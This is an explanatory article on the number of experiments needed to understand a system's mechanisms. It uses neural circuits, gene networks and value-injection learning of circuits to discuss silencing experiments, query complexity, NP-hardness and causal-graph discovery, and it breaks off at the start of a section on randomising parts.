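# How many experiments it takes to understand a system's mechanisms fully

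## What is an experiment on a system, and what would full understanding of it be?

Many systems produce their behaviour through the joint activity of many small parts, such as neurons in a brain, genes in a cell, or simple computing units in an artificial neural network. To find out how the parts produce the behaviour, researchers change some of them and observe what happens. For example, they might switch off a group of neurons and check whether the animal still responds to a smell. Each experiment takes time and money, so it matters how many experiments a given kind of understanding requires, and how fast that number grows with the size of the system.

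Estimates of how many experiments it takes to understand a system vary enormously. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, estimates that one modest kind of understanding would take about 40 experiments for a brain of a hundred billion neurons. For the most complete kinds, he concludes that the hardest cases would take more experiments than there are atoms in the observable universe, even in fairly small nervous systems, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The number depends partly on what the experimenter can change and record, but mostly on what counts as understanding.

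### Parts, silencing and readout

A *part* is the smallest unit the experimenter can change, and *n* is the number of parts. To *silence* a part is to hold it inactive throughout an experiment. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) models this as a neuron whose value stays at 0. Some techniques also let the experimenter set a part to another value, for instance by using light to make a neuron fire. The *readout* is whatever the experimenter records, often only whether the behaviour occurred. An *experiment*, which computer scientists call a query, is one choice of which parts to change and how, followed by one reading of the result.

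Such experiments can explain only what their readout records. In Ramaswamy's example, the readout is whether a trained animal recognises an odour and signals it correctly, so other aspects of its behaviour, such as how fast it moved, stay unexplained. Counting experiments is also much simpler if the same experiment always gives the same result. Ramaswamy (2018), in *A Procedural Roadblock to Mechanistic Understanding of Neural Circuits*, ensures this by assuming that the circuit is in exactly the same state before each trial. Real animals learn and tire, so laboratories have to repeat experiments and need more of them in total.

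### A circuit with four parts

In an example circuit, four parts, A, B, C and D, connect an input to an output. The experimenter leaves the input and output alone. The circuit follows the rules of Sharma and Srivastava's model, in which every neuron is on or off and reacts to its inputs one time step later. The input fires once and sets off A. A sets off B and C together, and C sets off D. B and D excite the output, C inhibits it, and the output fires whenever excitation exceeds inhibition. The behaviour has occurred if the output fires at any point.

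With nothing silenced, B's excitation and C's inhibition reach the output at the same step and cancel. One step later D's signal arrives alone, and the output fires. Since the experimenter can silence each part or leave it active, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 silencing patterns:

| Silenced | Left active | Behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C, D | yes |
| A | B, C, D | no |
| B | A, C, D | yes |
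| C | A, B, D | yes |
| D | A, B, C | no |
| A, B | C, D | no |
| A, C | B, D | no |
| A, D | B, C | no |
| B, C | A, D | no |
| B, D | A, C | no |
| C, D | A, B | yes |
| A, B, C | D | no |
| A, B, D | C | no |
| A, C, D | B | no |
| B, C, D | A | no |
| A, B, C, D | none | no |

A *sufficient set* is a group of parts that still produces the behaviour when all the others are silent. Ramaswamy calls this a "degenerate circuit", after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. The four in the table are the whole circuit, {A, C, D}, {A, B, D} and {A, B}. A sufficient set is *minimal* if it contains no smaller sufficient set. {A, B} and {A, C, D} are minimal, but {A, B, D} is not, because it still produces the behaviour without D. Only {A, B} is also *minimum*, the smallest sufficient set in the whole system. An experimenter who has arrived at {A, C, D} can try removing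 parts, find that every one is needed, and still not know that a smaller sufficient set exists.

A *vital part* belongs to every sufficient set. Here that is A and nothing else.

In a *monotone* system, leaving more parts active never stops the behaviour. This circuit is not monotone, because {A, B} produces the behaviour but adding C stops it. C cancels B's signal, and D is not active to supply another. Without the inhibitory connection from C to the output, the row for {A, B, C} would change to "yes" and the circuit would be monotone.

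Vital parts are easy to misidentify in non-monotone systems. In his 2018 paper, Ramaswamy describes the vital neurons as exactly those whose silencing abolishes the behaviour. That is correct for monotone systems, but D is a counterexample in this one, because silencing D alone stops the behaviour, yet {A, B} produces it without D. Ramaswamy's biological example is the T4 and T5 cells of the fruit fly, whose silencing abolishes the optomotor response, the fly's turning with a moving scene. This is the same type of result as the row for D. It shows that the otherwise intact fly needs those cells for the response, but not whether it would still need them if some other neurons were also silenced.

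Experimenters also find sufficient sets, though they often don't call them that. Ramaswamy cites a task in which animals can detect an object with their whiskers even without the barrel cortex, the region that receives signals from the whiskers. The rest of the brain is therefore a sufficient set for that task, though surely far from a minimal one.

### Why observation is not enough

Suppose the experimenter could record all four parts but change none of them. Whenever the input fires, A, B, C and D fire too and the behaviour follows; otherwise, nothing happens. Activity in each part therefore predicts the behaviour perfectly, even in B, which contributes nothing in the intact circuit because C always cancels its signal. B and the behaviour occur together because A drives both B and the chain that produces the behaviour, not because one causes the other. Ramaswamy points out that brain imaging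 on its own shows only which neurons' activity is correlated with the stimulus or behaviour. Finding the causes generally takes several interventions.

An experiment may need to change several parts at once, because changing one at a time can mislead. If two parts, B and C, can each cover for the loss of the other, the behaviour survives when either is silenced alone and stops only when both are. *Challenges of understanding brain function by selective modulation of neuronal subpopulations* (Kumar, Vlachos and colleagues, 2013) shows that one extra connection can create this sort of difficulty. In a chain of three groups of neurons, each feeding the next, an experimenter can work out each group's contribution by changing its activity separately. If the third group also connects back to the second, the experimenter has to change those two both separately and together.

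Forcing parts on gives further information. When an experimenter silences A and holds D active, the output fires, so stimulation can replace even a vital part. Adding this option also increases the number of possible experiments. With three options for each part (leave it alone, hold it off, or hold it on), four parts allow 81 combinations instead of 16.

### A test of full understanding

Neuroscience has no standard definition of understanding a circuit, so Ramaswamy proposes a test instead. People who understand something can answer questions about it quickly. Anyone who fully understands a circuit should therefore be able to quickly answer basic questions about which parts are sufficient for the behaviour and which are necessary. He lists six such questions for neural circuits. For the four-part circuit, they would include which parts are vital and whether a sufficient set of exactly three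 parts exists. Anyone with the table can answer these in seconds.

The table passes the test only because it is short. Each added part doubles the number of rows, so nobody could store a table for a few hundred parts, let alone fill it in. Ramaswamy's formal definition excludes such tables because it requires a condensed description whose length stays manageable as the circuit grows. The example's wiring rules are such a description, since a few sentences contain all the information in the 16 rows. But someone who has only the rules must work out the answers instead of looking them up, which may take a very long time for a large circuit.

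This standard is demanding, and a scientist who only wants a short description that predicts well could reasonably decline it. But it is exact enough to prove things about.

### Counting experiments and counting steps

*Query complexity* is the number of experiments a procedure needs, as a function of n, not counting any computation. *Running time* is the number of computing steps, including those used to choose and interpret experiments. The two can differ greatly. Filling in the table row by row takes 2ⁿ experiments but very little computation to choose or interpret them. Someone who already has the wiring and the rules for every part can run simulations instead of experiments, but may still need an enormous calculation to find the minimum sufficient set.

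Exact totals depend on equipment, so theorists ask instead how the total grows with n. Ramaswamy borrows this from computer science, where better hardware changes the number of steps by a constant factor, roughly speaking, and leaves the growth as it was. Growth is *polynomial* if the total stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, give or take a constant factor. It is *exponential* if the total multiplies with every added part, as 2ⁿ does. At one experiment per second, with no breaks:

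| n | n² experiments | n³ experiments | 2ⁿ experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 (under 2 minutes) | 1,000 (17 minutes) | 1,024 (17 minutes) |
| 20 | 400 (7 minutes) | 8,000 (2.2 hours) | 1,048,576 (12 days) |
| 302 | 91,204 (25 hours) | 27,543,608 (319 days) | about 8 × 10⁹⁰ (about 3 × 10⁸³ years) |

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. For the last column, even a laboratory that worked a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more parts.

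Polynomial growth doesn't guarantee that the experiments are practical either. The worm lives for only a few weeks, so one individual can't undergo 319 days of experiments. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) gives the extreme example of a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps and could never finish even at n = 10. Theorists still treat "polynomial" as a stand-in for "feasible", based on the thesis that a natural problem has a usable method exactly when it has a polynomial one.

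These growth rates usually describe the *worst case*. Cook defines the running time at a given size as the maximum over all inputs of that size, so a single very hard system sets the figure for its whole class, even if the typical member is easy. Ramaswamy notes this caveat about his own result, which guarantees only that some circuits are hard.

### P, NP and reductions

The conjecture behind results like his is about the difference between finding a solution and checking one. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a *clique* of 300. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up all 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300,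 and there are far too many to try.

P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions some method can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most complexity theorists believe they differ. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the question was still open on 3 December 2026, about a week after OpenAI and Anthropic announced proofs for a simpler related problem.

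A *reduction* is a fast procedure for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. Suppose we want to find 300 users of whom no two are friends. If we swap "friends" and "strangers" throughout the data, every such group becomes a clique. A fast method for finding cliques would therefore also find groups of strangers, so if there is no fast method for finding groups of strangers, there is none for finding cliques.

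A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast general method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, so none exists unless P = NP. The clique problem is NP-hard, and Ramaswamy's proofs work by turning friendship networks of this sort into neural circuits. NP-hardness is also about the worst case. Fortnow remarks on the blog Computational Complexity that P and NP could differ while existing software solves the instances people care about well. Cook allows that even if P and NP differ, every NP problem might have a polynomial-time method that works on "most" inputs.

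### Many possibilities do not make a problem hard

Biologists worried about the number of experiments needed before anyone had proved such theorems about neural circuits. Koch (2012), in *Modular Biological Complexity*, wrote that completely understanding a living system requires probing a large fraction of the interactions among its very different components, which he called very difficult. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports his estimate that 2 million neurons would take around 10 million years, based on the pace at which computers improve. Kumar and colleagues argued that an experimenter would have to modulate every combination of a network's nodes, and counted 52 combinations for five nodes and 115,975 for ten. Those are Bell numbers, which count the ways of dividing a collection into groups. There are fewer subsets of nodes to silence,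 32 for five nodes and 1,024 for ten, but their number still doubles with each added node.

However, a problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be solved in few steps. Ramaswamy's counterexample is finding the shortest route on a road map. With 20 towns and a road between every two of them, there are about 17 million billion routes from one given town to another that visit no town twice. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest in a number of steps that grows as the square of the number of towns, so roughly 400 here. Working outwards from the start, it repeatedly takes the nearest town whose distance is not yet fixed and fixes that distance. No other route to that town can be shorter, because it would have to pass through a town at least as far away. The algorithm then checks whether the roads out of that town shorten the best known distance to any other. Each fixed distance rules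 out an immense number of routes, so the algorithm never has to examine them.

Experiments on a system sometimes allow a similar shortcut. If C did not inhibit the output, the four-part circuit would be monotone, so silencing more parts could never restore the behaviour. A single experiment showing that silencing A stops the behaviour would then settle all eight rows in which A is silent. With the inhibition in place, this inference fails, because silencing D stops the behaviour but silencing C as well restores it.

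## How many experiments are needed when only the final output can be observed?

The shortcut for monotone systems doesn't work if the experimenter knows only that every silencing pattern gives either yes or no. Each experiment fills in one of the table's 2ⁿ rows. When one row is left, two systems still fit all the observations, one with a yes in that row and one with a no. Only the last experiment can tell them apart, so the full table takes 2ⁿ experiments. This follows from counting alone, without any assumption about P and NP.

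An arbitrary table is a harsh test, though. Forty parts allow 2^(2⁴⁰) different tables, a number with more than 300 billion digits. Nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the table itself, so Ramaswamy's definition of understanding excludes them. But the bound still matters, because some systems with short descriptions also take many experiments to work out.

### A monotone system with a hidden set

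One example is a system of n parts that produces the behaviour whenever more than k parts are active and never when fewer than k are. Of the sets with exactly k parts, at most one, called the hidden set, produces the behaviour. The system is monotone, because adding any part to the hidden set brings the number of active parts above k. It can also be described very briefly by giving the value of k and listing the hidden set's members.

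Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a sufficient set of k parts exists. With four parts and k = 2, there are six possible pairs. The output is always yes when three or four parts are active and always no when one or none is, so only experiments on pairs are informative. If five pairs have failed, the sixth may or may not be sufficient, so the experimenter has to test all six.

The same reasoning covers every possible strategy. Theorists picture an *adversary* who answers the experiments without choosing a system in advance, and only has to keep the answers consistent with at least one system. Here the adversary says no to every set of k parts. As long as one such set remains untested, the answers fit both a system in which that set is the hidden one and a system with no hidden set, so an experimenter who stops early can be wrong. Certainty therefore requires testing all C(n, k)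 sets in the worst case, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of n. For n = 40 and k = 20, there are 137,846,528,820 sets, and testing them all at one per second takes more than 4,000 years. Testing the sets in random order only halves the expected time, and only if a hidden set exists.

Two components are enough to build such a system with 40 parts. One fires when more than 20 of the parts are active, and the other fires when all 20 members of the hidden set are active. The behaviour occurs if either fires. The experimenter can change the 40 parts but not the two components. If they could switch off the first component, a single experiment with all 40 parts active would show whether the second exists. Silencing the 40 parts one at a time would then identify its 20 inputs, for a total of 41 experiments.

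A system can also require many experiments when its complete list of minimal sufficient sets is short. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives a monotone example whose parts come in pairs. The behaviour occurs if both members of any pair are active. It also occurs if all members of a hidden selection are active, where the selection contains one part from each pair. With 20 pairs, the complete list has 21 entries: the 20 pairs and the selection. But there are 2²⁰ possible selections, and an experiment can rule out at most one of them. In the worst case the experimenter needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 experiments, after which the last selection follows by elimination. At one experiment per second, that takes 12 days, and 40 pairs would take about 35,000 years. In both systems an experimenter can find some minimal sufficient set quickly, but needs many more experiments to be sure of the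 others.

### Nine genes and ten experiments

Observing every part instead of only the output doesn't always help. *The Computational and Experimental Complexity of Gene Perturbations for Regulatory Network Search* (Danks, Glymour and Spirtes, 2003) studies experiments that measure the activity of all the genes in a network. The experimenter can leave each gene alone, knock it out, or make it overactive. Gene X directly regulates gene Y if some change in X changes Y while all other genes are held fixed.

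One experiment that shows such an effect, compared with a suitable control, is enough to establish it. Ruling it out is much harder, because X might influence Y only when the other genes are in one particular combination of states. The experimenter has to try all three states of X under every combination for the other n − 2 genes. The worst case is therefore a network in which no gene regulates any other. For this case, Danks and colleagues give a total of n × (n − 1) × 3 × 3ⁿ⁻² experiments, which is 472,392 for nine genes. This total counts experiments separately for each ordered pair of genes. Since one experiment measures all the genes, it can provide data on many pairs. Nine genes allow only 3⁹ = 19,683 different settings, though that number also triples with every added gene.

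They then looked at real data on nine yeast genes involved in processing the sugar galactose. Another team had measured the genes in ten experiments, one with normal yeast and nine with a single gene knocked out. Nine genes have 72 possible direct influences on one another, each present or absent, which makes 2⁷², or more than 4 × 10²¹, possible networks. After the ten experiments, at least about 10¹⁸ networks still fitted the data.

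That figure depends on a generous criterion for fit. Danks and colleagues accept a network if it can account for every observed difference and contains no influence that the experiments have ruled out. Ruling out a single influence takes 3⁸ = 6,561 experiments, so ten experiments could not rule out any, and a network that fits will still fit after almost any influence is added. They also made a narrower count of the networks that their algorithm builds from small sets of regulators, which leaves out most such additions. The algorithm's first two steps produced 3,110,400 networks, and they estimated about 1.2 billion after the third.

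If each experiment eliminated half of the 10¹⁸ candidates, 60 more experiments would be enough. However, such experiments may not exist, and finding the best sequence is a huge calculation, since the 19,673 untried settings can be ordered in 19,673! ways. Danks and colleagues suggest choosing one experiment at a time, by calculating how many networks each would leave on average. In their three-gene example, 64 networks are possible at the start. Knocking out gene 1 would leave an average of 41, and knocking out genes 1 and 2 together would leave 56, so the single knockout is the better choice. Even so, they conclude that gene perturbation is good for confirming a network that other methods have suggested, but not for finding one.

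Counting the remaining candidates is easier when the unknown part of a system is small. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) counts the candidate keys for locked computer chips. The analyst knows the wiring of such a chip but not the secret key that its behavior also depends on. For each test, the analyst enters the known inputs into a model of the chip and works out the value of every gate that no longer depends on the key. Usually only a small part of the design remains, because most of a chip does not depend on the key. The analyst then counts the keys that would produce all the observed outputs.

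### Setting any part of a circuit

In the gene experiments, the experimenter sees every part but has limited control over them. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2006) study the reverse case in *Learning a circuit by injecting values*, where the experimenter can set every part but sees only one output. They call such an experiment a *value injection query*.

The parts in this model are the wires of a circuit. Each wire has a value, such as on or off, which a gate computes from the values of other wires, called its *inputs*. A wire without inputs has a fixed default value. The circuit has no loops, so no wire affects itself. An experiment fixes some wires at chosen values, overriding their gates, and leaves the others free. The *fan-in* of a circuit is the largest number of inputs to any gate, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest path from any wire to the output.

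The goal is a model that is *behaviourally equivalent* to the circuit, meaning it gives the same output as the circuit in every possible experiment. If the circuit has n on/off wires, each can be fixed on, fixed off or left free, so the model must match the circuit in all 3ⁿ combinations. A model that only predicts how the undisturbed circuit responds to its normal inputs is not enough.

### Test paths

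The main technique is to make one wire visible at the output by holding other wires fixed. A *test path* for a wire is a chain of free wires leading from it to the output. The experimenter fixes the *side wires*, which are the other inputs to the wires along the chain, so that they don't interfere.

Consider a circuit with four parts, P, Q, R and S, and an output. P, Q and R have no inputs. P and Q are on by default, and R is off. S is on if P and Q are both on, and the output is on if R or S is on. The experimenter knows none of this, except that no gate has more than two inputs and that no part feeds another both directly and through a third. They can learn the circuit by working backwards from the output:

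1. They fix all four parts in each of the 16 possible combinations. Once R and S are fixed, changing P and Q makes no difference, and no other pair of parts has this property. So R and S are the inputs to the output, which is on if either of them is.
2. With R fixed off, the output is on when S is on and off when S is off. The output therefore shows the value of S. With R fixed on, the output would always be on and would show nothing.
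3. They keep R off, leave S free, and fix P and Q in each of the four combinations. The output is on only when both are on, so S needs both.
4. To see R, they fix S off and leave R free. In all four combinations of P and Q the output stays off, so R is off by default and neither P nor Q affects it.
5. To see P, they fix Q on and R off and leave P and S free. The output now shows P's default value. One more experiment, with P fixed on and Q free, does the same for Q.

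This takes 16 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 26 experiments, after which the experimenter can predict the output for all 81 combinations.

The condition about feeding a part both directly and through a third part was necessary. Suppose P copied Q instead of being on by default. S would still be on exactly when Q is on, as long as P was free, and fixing P would remove the difference between the two circuits. No experiment could distinguish them, so they would be behaviourally equivalent even though only one has a connection from Q to P. Knowing the outcome of every possible experiment therefore isn't always enough to determine the wiring.

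### How depth and fan-in affect the number

*Learning a circuit by injecting values* shows that an experimenter can learn two large classes of circuits in polynomial time. One contains all circuits with constant fan-in and logarithmic depth. Constant fan-in means that the limit on the number of inputs doesn't grow with the size of the circuit, and logarithmic depth means that the longest path grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. The other class contains circuits of constant depth made from AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs per gate. (An AND gate is on if all its inputs are on, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate if its input is off.)

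In a circuit of two-input gates, a path of depth d has up to d side wires. These have up to 2^d combinations of values, and perhaps only one lets the signal through. Ten gates give up to 1,024 combinations, and 100 gates give up to about 10³⁰. If d grows as the logarithm of n, 2^d grows only as a power of n. AND and OR gates can have many more inputs because most combinations are useless for testing. The experimenter has to fix all the side wires on to get a signal through an AND gate, and all of them off for an OR gate.

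Without restrictions like these, even full control over the wires is not enough to learn every circuit efficiently. Circuits of AND and OR gates with unlimited depth and fan-in can require exponentially many experiments, which a faster computer would not reduce. If each gate has at most two inputs but depth is still unlimited, the paper proves that learning the circuit is NP-hard. This limits only total running time, and only if P ≠ NP. The exponential bound doesn't automatically carry over to two-input gates, because replacing a large gate with a chain of small ones gives the experimenter extra wires to set. Learning is also NP-hard for bounded-depth circuits of AND and OR gates with unlimited fan-in if they may also contain a single gate that turns on when at least two of its inputs are on.

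*Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2008) gives a second construction, based on the clique problem, in which information can stay out of reach even when the experimenter controls everything. Each wire in these circuits can have many possible values instead of two.

For a clique of 300 Facebook users, the circuit has 300 wires, and the experimenter can set each one to any user's name. A signal with an unknown starting value travels along a chain of 44,850 gates, one for every pair of these wires. Each gate passes the signal on if the two named users are friends, and otherwise replaces it with a dummy value. The experimenter can also set the wires of the chain, but that overwrites the signal. The experimenter can see the starting value only by naming 300 users who are all friends with each other. A method that could learn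 all such circuits would therefore have to find cliques.

The calculation is as much an obstacle here as the number of experiments. Someone who already knew all the friendships would need only one experiment to read the starting value, but would have to find a clique to know which experiment to run. Angluin and colleagues present this as evidence, but not proof, that learning such circuits is intractable. A polynomial-time method for learning them would lead to a clique-finding method whose running time grew as the same fixed power of the number of people, whatever the size of the clique. Most specialists doubt that such a clique-finding method exists.

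### Circuits with few shortcuts

Depth is no longer a problem if the wiring contains no *shortcuts*, which are direct connections between two wires that are also connected by a longer path. The 2008 paper calls a circuit with no shortcuts *transitively reduced*. One example is a circuit arranged in layers, where each wire feeds only the next layer.

Shortcuts cause trouble because they give one wire two conflicting roles. In the version of the small circuit where P copies Q, Q feeds S both directly and through P. The experimenter has to hold Q on to see P at the output, but has to change Q to find out how P responds to it. This conflict never arises in a transitively reduced circuit, because no input of a wire is a side wire on that wire's test path.

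The algorithm for these circuits works backwards from the output, much as in the example. For each wire and each pair of values it can take, the algorithm stores one test path that distinguishes the two values. With n wires and s possible values per wire, it stores fewer than ns² paths. To extend a path by one step, the experimenter tries every way of fixing up to 2k additional wires, where k is the fan-in. This takes on the order of n²ᵏs²ᵏ experiments. Multiplying the two counts gives a total of order n²ᵏ⁺¹s²ᵏ⁺², regardless of the circuit's depth. Theorists abbreviate this to (ns)^O(k), meaning ns raised to a power at most proportional to k.

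That is polynomial for constant k, but it can still be enormous. For 302 on/off wires with two inputs each, the formula gives 302⁵ × 2⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ experiments, which would take 5 million years at one per second. With ten inputs each, the number is around 5 × 10⁵⁸. These are upper limits for one algorithm, ignoring constant factors, and a better method might need far fewer. Each experiment is fairly simple, because the number of wires it fixes is at most proportional to k times the depth. This matters in genetics, where researchers want to manipulate as few genes as possible.

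Most circuits have some shortcuts, so the paper also measures how many there are. The *shortcut width* of a wire is the number of other wires that both affect it, directly or indirectly, and feed directly into something it affects. In the version where P copies Q, the shortcut width of P is 1, because of Q. The shortcut width of a circuit, b, is the largest value for any of its wires. A second algorithm tries out the possible values of the shortcut wires instead of holding them fixed, and needs (ns)^O(k+b) experiments. The limit on b matters because b can be large even when each gate has few inputs. The gates in the clique circuit have only three inputs each, but its shortcut width is one less than the size of the clique, or 299 in the Facebook example.

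### Graded and noisy parts

Genes and neurons can be partly active. The 2008 paper extends its results to circuits whose wires can have any value between 0 and 1 by rounding the values to a finite scale. This works if no gate magnifies small changes in its inputs by more than a constant factor L. Errors can grow at every step, so deeper circuits need a finer scale. For a final error of at most 1/N, a circuit of depth d needs a scale with N(3L)^d points. With L = 2 and a permitted error of 0.1, that is 77,760 points at depth 5 and about 600 million at depth 10. Polynomial-time learning is still possible if depth grows only logarithmically and fan-in, shortcut width and L stay constant, but the learned model is approximate.

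Test paths are less sensitive in circuits whose gates involve chance. *Learning Acyclic Probabilistic Circuits Using Test Paths* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2009) studies such circuits, where the experimenter has to repeat each experiment to estimate how often the output is on. In one example, two wires copy a third, and the probability that the output is on is the average of the two copies. When both copies are free, switching the third wire on raises that probability from 0 to 1. A test path has to hold one copy fixed, so the same switch changes the probability by only a half. Such losses can build up along a path, but if depth is logarithmic and fan-in constant, they stay small enough for the experimenter to learn an approximate model of an on/off circuit in polynomial time.

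Angluin and colleagues prove that when wires can take more than two values, every test path may miss a difference that another experiment shows with certainty. For example, suppose a wire with four values carries two bits. The first is a coin flip, and the second matches the first if the signal is off and is its opposite if the signal is on. Two further wires take one bit each, and the output is on if they differ. When both of these wires are free, the output always matches the signal. A test path leaves only one free, so the output is a coin flip whatever the signal is.

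Their remedy is a stronger experiment that changes the values on a wire according to a rule instead of holding the wire at one value. In this example, the experimenter could replace the first bit with the result of comparing the two bits, so that a single path carries the whole signal. Quantum circuits are even harder to learn. Kun and Reyzin (2015), in *Open Problem*, defined a version of value injection for them and concluded that learning them would probably require new ideas.

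### Control compared with observation

An experimenter can have more or less control over a system, and see more or less of it. For circuits with constant fan-in, the effects on running time are:

| Access | Logarithmic depth | Unlimited depth |
|---|---|---|
| Set the inputs, see the output | no polynomial-time method, under cryptographic assumptions | no polynomial-time method, under cryptographic assumptions |
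| Set any part, see the output | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Set any part, see every part | polynomial | polynomial |

The result in the first row depends on codes being hard to break. Circuits of logarithmic depth can compute functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. If those functions are secure, nobody can efficiently learn such circuits from inputs and outputs alone. Setting the internal wires removes this obstacle because the experimenter no longer has to work out all the steps at once.

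When every part is visible, the experimenter can study each gate on its own, so depth no longer matters. *Identification of genetic networks by strategic gene disruptions and gene overexpressions* (Akutsu, Kuhara and colleagues, 2003) analyses how many experiments this takes for genes that are either on or off, and how many genes each experiment must change. The problem is tractable, and sometimes easy, if each gene has only a few regulators. *Identification of genetic networks from a small number of gene expression patterns* (Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara, 1999) proves that a few observations can be enough if each one records the state of all the genes before and after a step.

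As a rough calculation, suppose that 1,000 genes each have at most two regulators. For any one gene, there are 499,500 possible pairs of regulators and 16 possible rules for each pair, or about 8 million candidates. Each time the experimenter puts all the genes into random states and reads them one step later, any given wrong candidate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of being ruled out. After about 425 such experiments, the chance that any wrong candidate remains for any gene is below 1%. Doubling the number of genes adds only about 32 experiments.

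Danks and colleagues also assumed that every gene is visible, but they found that the number of experiments needed grows exponentially in the worst case. They set no limit on how many regulators a gene can have, so one gene's influence on another can depend on the exact state of all the others. They also criticised the assumptions behind the more optimistic results. Real gene activity is not simply on or off, and wherever a researcher sets the threshold, significant differences between levels on the same side of it can be lost. Current techniques also cannot set a gene's activity to any chosen level.

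They also showed that an experimenter who can see every gene can still be misled by changing only one at a time. In their example, gene B copies gene A, and gene D is on if A, B and C are all in the same state. Normally all four are on. Knocking out A turns off B and D, and knocking out B or C turns off D. A method that Ideker, Thorsson and Karp proposed in 2000 looks for the smallest sets of genes that could explain these changes. Its result is that B and C regulate D and that A acts only through B. This explains all the data but is wrong, because A also affects D directly. D would be off with only B and C knocked out, but on with A knocked out as well.

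Restricting the rules can make up for having no limit on the number of inputs. *Efficiently Learning the Topology and Behavior of a Networked Dynamical System* (Rosenkrantz, Adiga and colleagues, 2022) considers parts that turn on when enough of their inputs are on, where a part may be one of its own inputs. Suppose part 9 has inputs 2, 5, 7 and itself, and needs two of them on. The experimenter first turns on part 1, then parts 1 and 2, and keeps adding one part at a time. Part 9 first responds when part 5 is added, so 5 is an input. Next, with parts 1 to 5 on, the experimenter leaves out each of the first four in turn. Only leaving out part 2 stops the response, so 2 is the only other input among the first five, and part 9 needs two inputs on. Finally, the experimenter turns on part 2 together with each part after 5 in turn, and finds that 7 and 9 are also inputs.

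Each experiment shows how all the parts respond, so the experimenter can study many of them at once. Rosenkrantz and colleagues prove that if the experimenter plans every experiment in advance, the number needed grows at most as n², where n is the number of parts. If each experiment can depend on earlier results, the number grows at most as n + m log n, where m is the number of connections, so sparse networks need fewer experiments. Rosenkrantz and colleagues also prove that no advance plan with fewer than about n log n experiments can succeed in every case.

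Laboratories can sometimes add control and observation at selected points in a system. *SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing* (2018) describes this for computer chips. A program searches for an input on which two candidate designs that both fit the data would behave differently, and the analyst applies that input to the real chip. Measuring the voltage at an internal point makes that point an extra output, so the program can choose which points to measure as well as which input to apply. It can then find useful tests even when the two designs would produce identical normal outputs.

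### What counterexamples add

Some results assume that the experimenter can also use an *equivalence oracle*. The experimenter proposes a complete model of the system, and the oracle either confirms it or supplies a *counterexample*, an experiment whose outcome the model gets wrong.

*Learning a circuit by injecting values* gives polynomial-time methods that use value injection and an equivalence oracle. They work for all circuits of any depth that either have constant fan-in or consist of AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. These include the circuits that would otherwise require exponentially many experiments.

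The experimenter can trace a counterexample to a single gate by fixing more and more wires, one at a time, as long as the model and the real circuit still give different outputs. When no more wires can be fixed without removing the difference, some free wire has all its inputs fixed, and the model has the wrong rule for its gate. The number of experiments this takes is roughly proportional to n. With constant fan-in, each gate has only polynomially many candidate rules to eliminate, so the process soon ends.

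In Angluin's example with 20 pairs of parts, the experimenter might need 1,048,575 experiments without counterexamples from the oracle. With them, Angluin's algorithm needs at most 22 proposed models and 840 experiments. The experimenter can propose that the 20 pairs are the only minimal sufficient sets, and the oracle then returns the hidden selection as the counterexample, so the experimenter doesn't have to search for it.

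Angluin describes a substitute for such an oracle, which no laboratory has. Experimenters test the proposed model on randomly chosen experiments and treat any wrong prediction as a counterexample. If a model is wrong about at least 1% of experiments, the chance that it passes 459 random tests is less than 1%. This gives experimenters a model that is probably right about most experiments of the kind they sampled. Random testing would almost certainly miss the hidden set among 40 parts, because a model without that set is wrong about only one of the 2⁴⁰ silencing patterns, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

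## How many interventions does it take to find which parts influence which?

Finding out which parts directly influence which others is a less demanding goal than predicting the outcome of every possible experiment. If the experimenter can measure every part and a few assumptions hold, ten experiments are enough for a system of 1,000 parts, although each must be repeated many times.

The result is a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from X to Y whenever X directly influences Y. "Directly" means what it did in the gene experiments, so if X acts on Z only through Y, the graph has arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z, but none from X to Z.

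### What observation leaves open

Suppose the true graph is the chain X → Y → Z, and the experimenter records all the parts many times without changing any of them. X and Z are correlated, but the correlation disappears if the experimenter looks only at recordings in which Y has the same value. So X and Z have no direct link. But the same pattern appears if the chain runs the other way, or if Y drives both X and Z.

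If X and Z both drive Y instead, they are uncorrelated overall but correlated among recordings with the same value of Y. For example, if Y is on exactly when X or Z is on, a recording with Y on and X off must have Z on. Observation can therefore show which pairs are linked and the direction of some arrows. The worst case is a graph in which every pair is linked, because then observation can't show the direction of any arrow. The parts could be in any order, with earlier ones influencing later ones, and eight parts have 40,320 possible orders.

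### Randomising parts

To find the remaining directions, the experimenter *randomises* some parts, which means setting their values by chance, for instance with a coin toss before each repetition. A randomised part's usual causes no longer affect it, so if another part is still correlated with it, the randomised part must be influencing the other.

An experiment now means choosing one set of parts to randomise, then repeating the trial with that set as many times as it takes to learn how often each combination of values occurs. Each experiment therefore gives much more information than in the earlier counts, where it gave a single reading.

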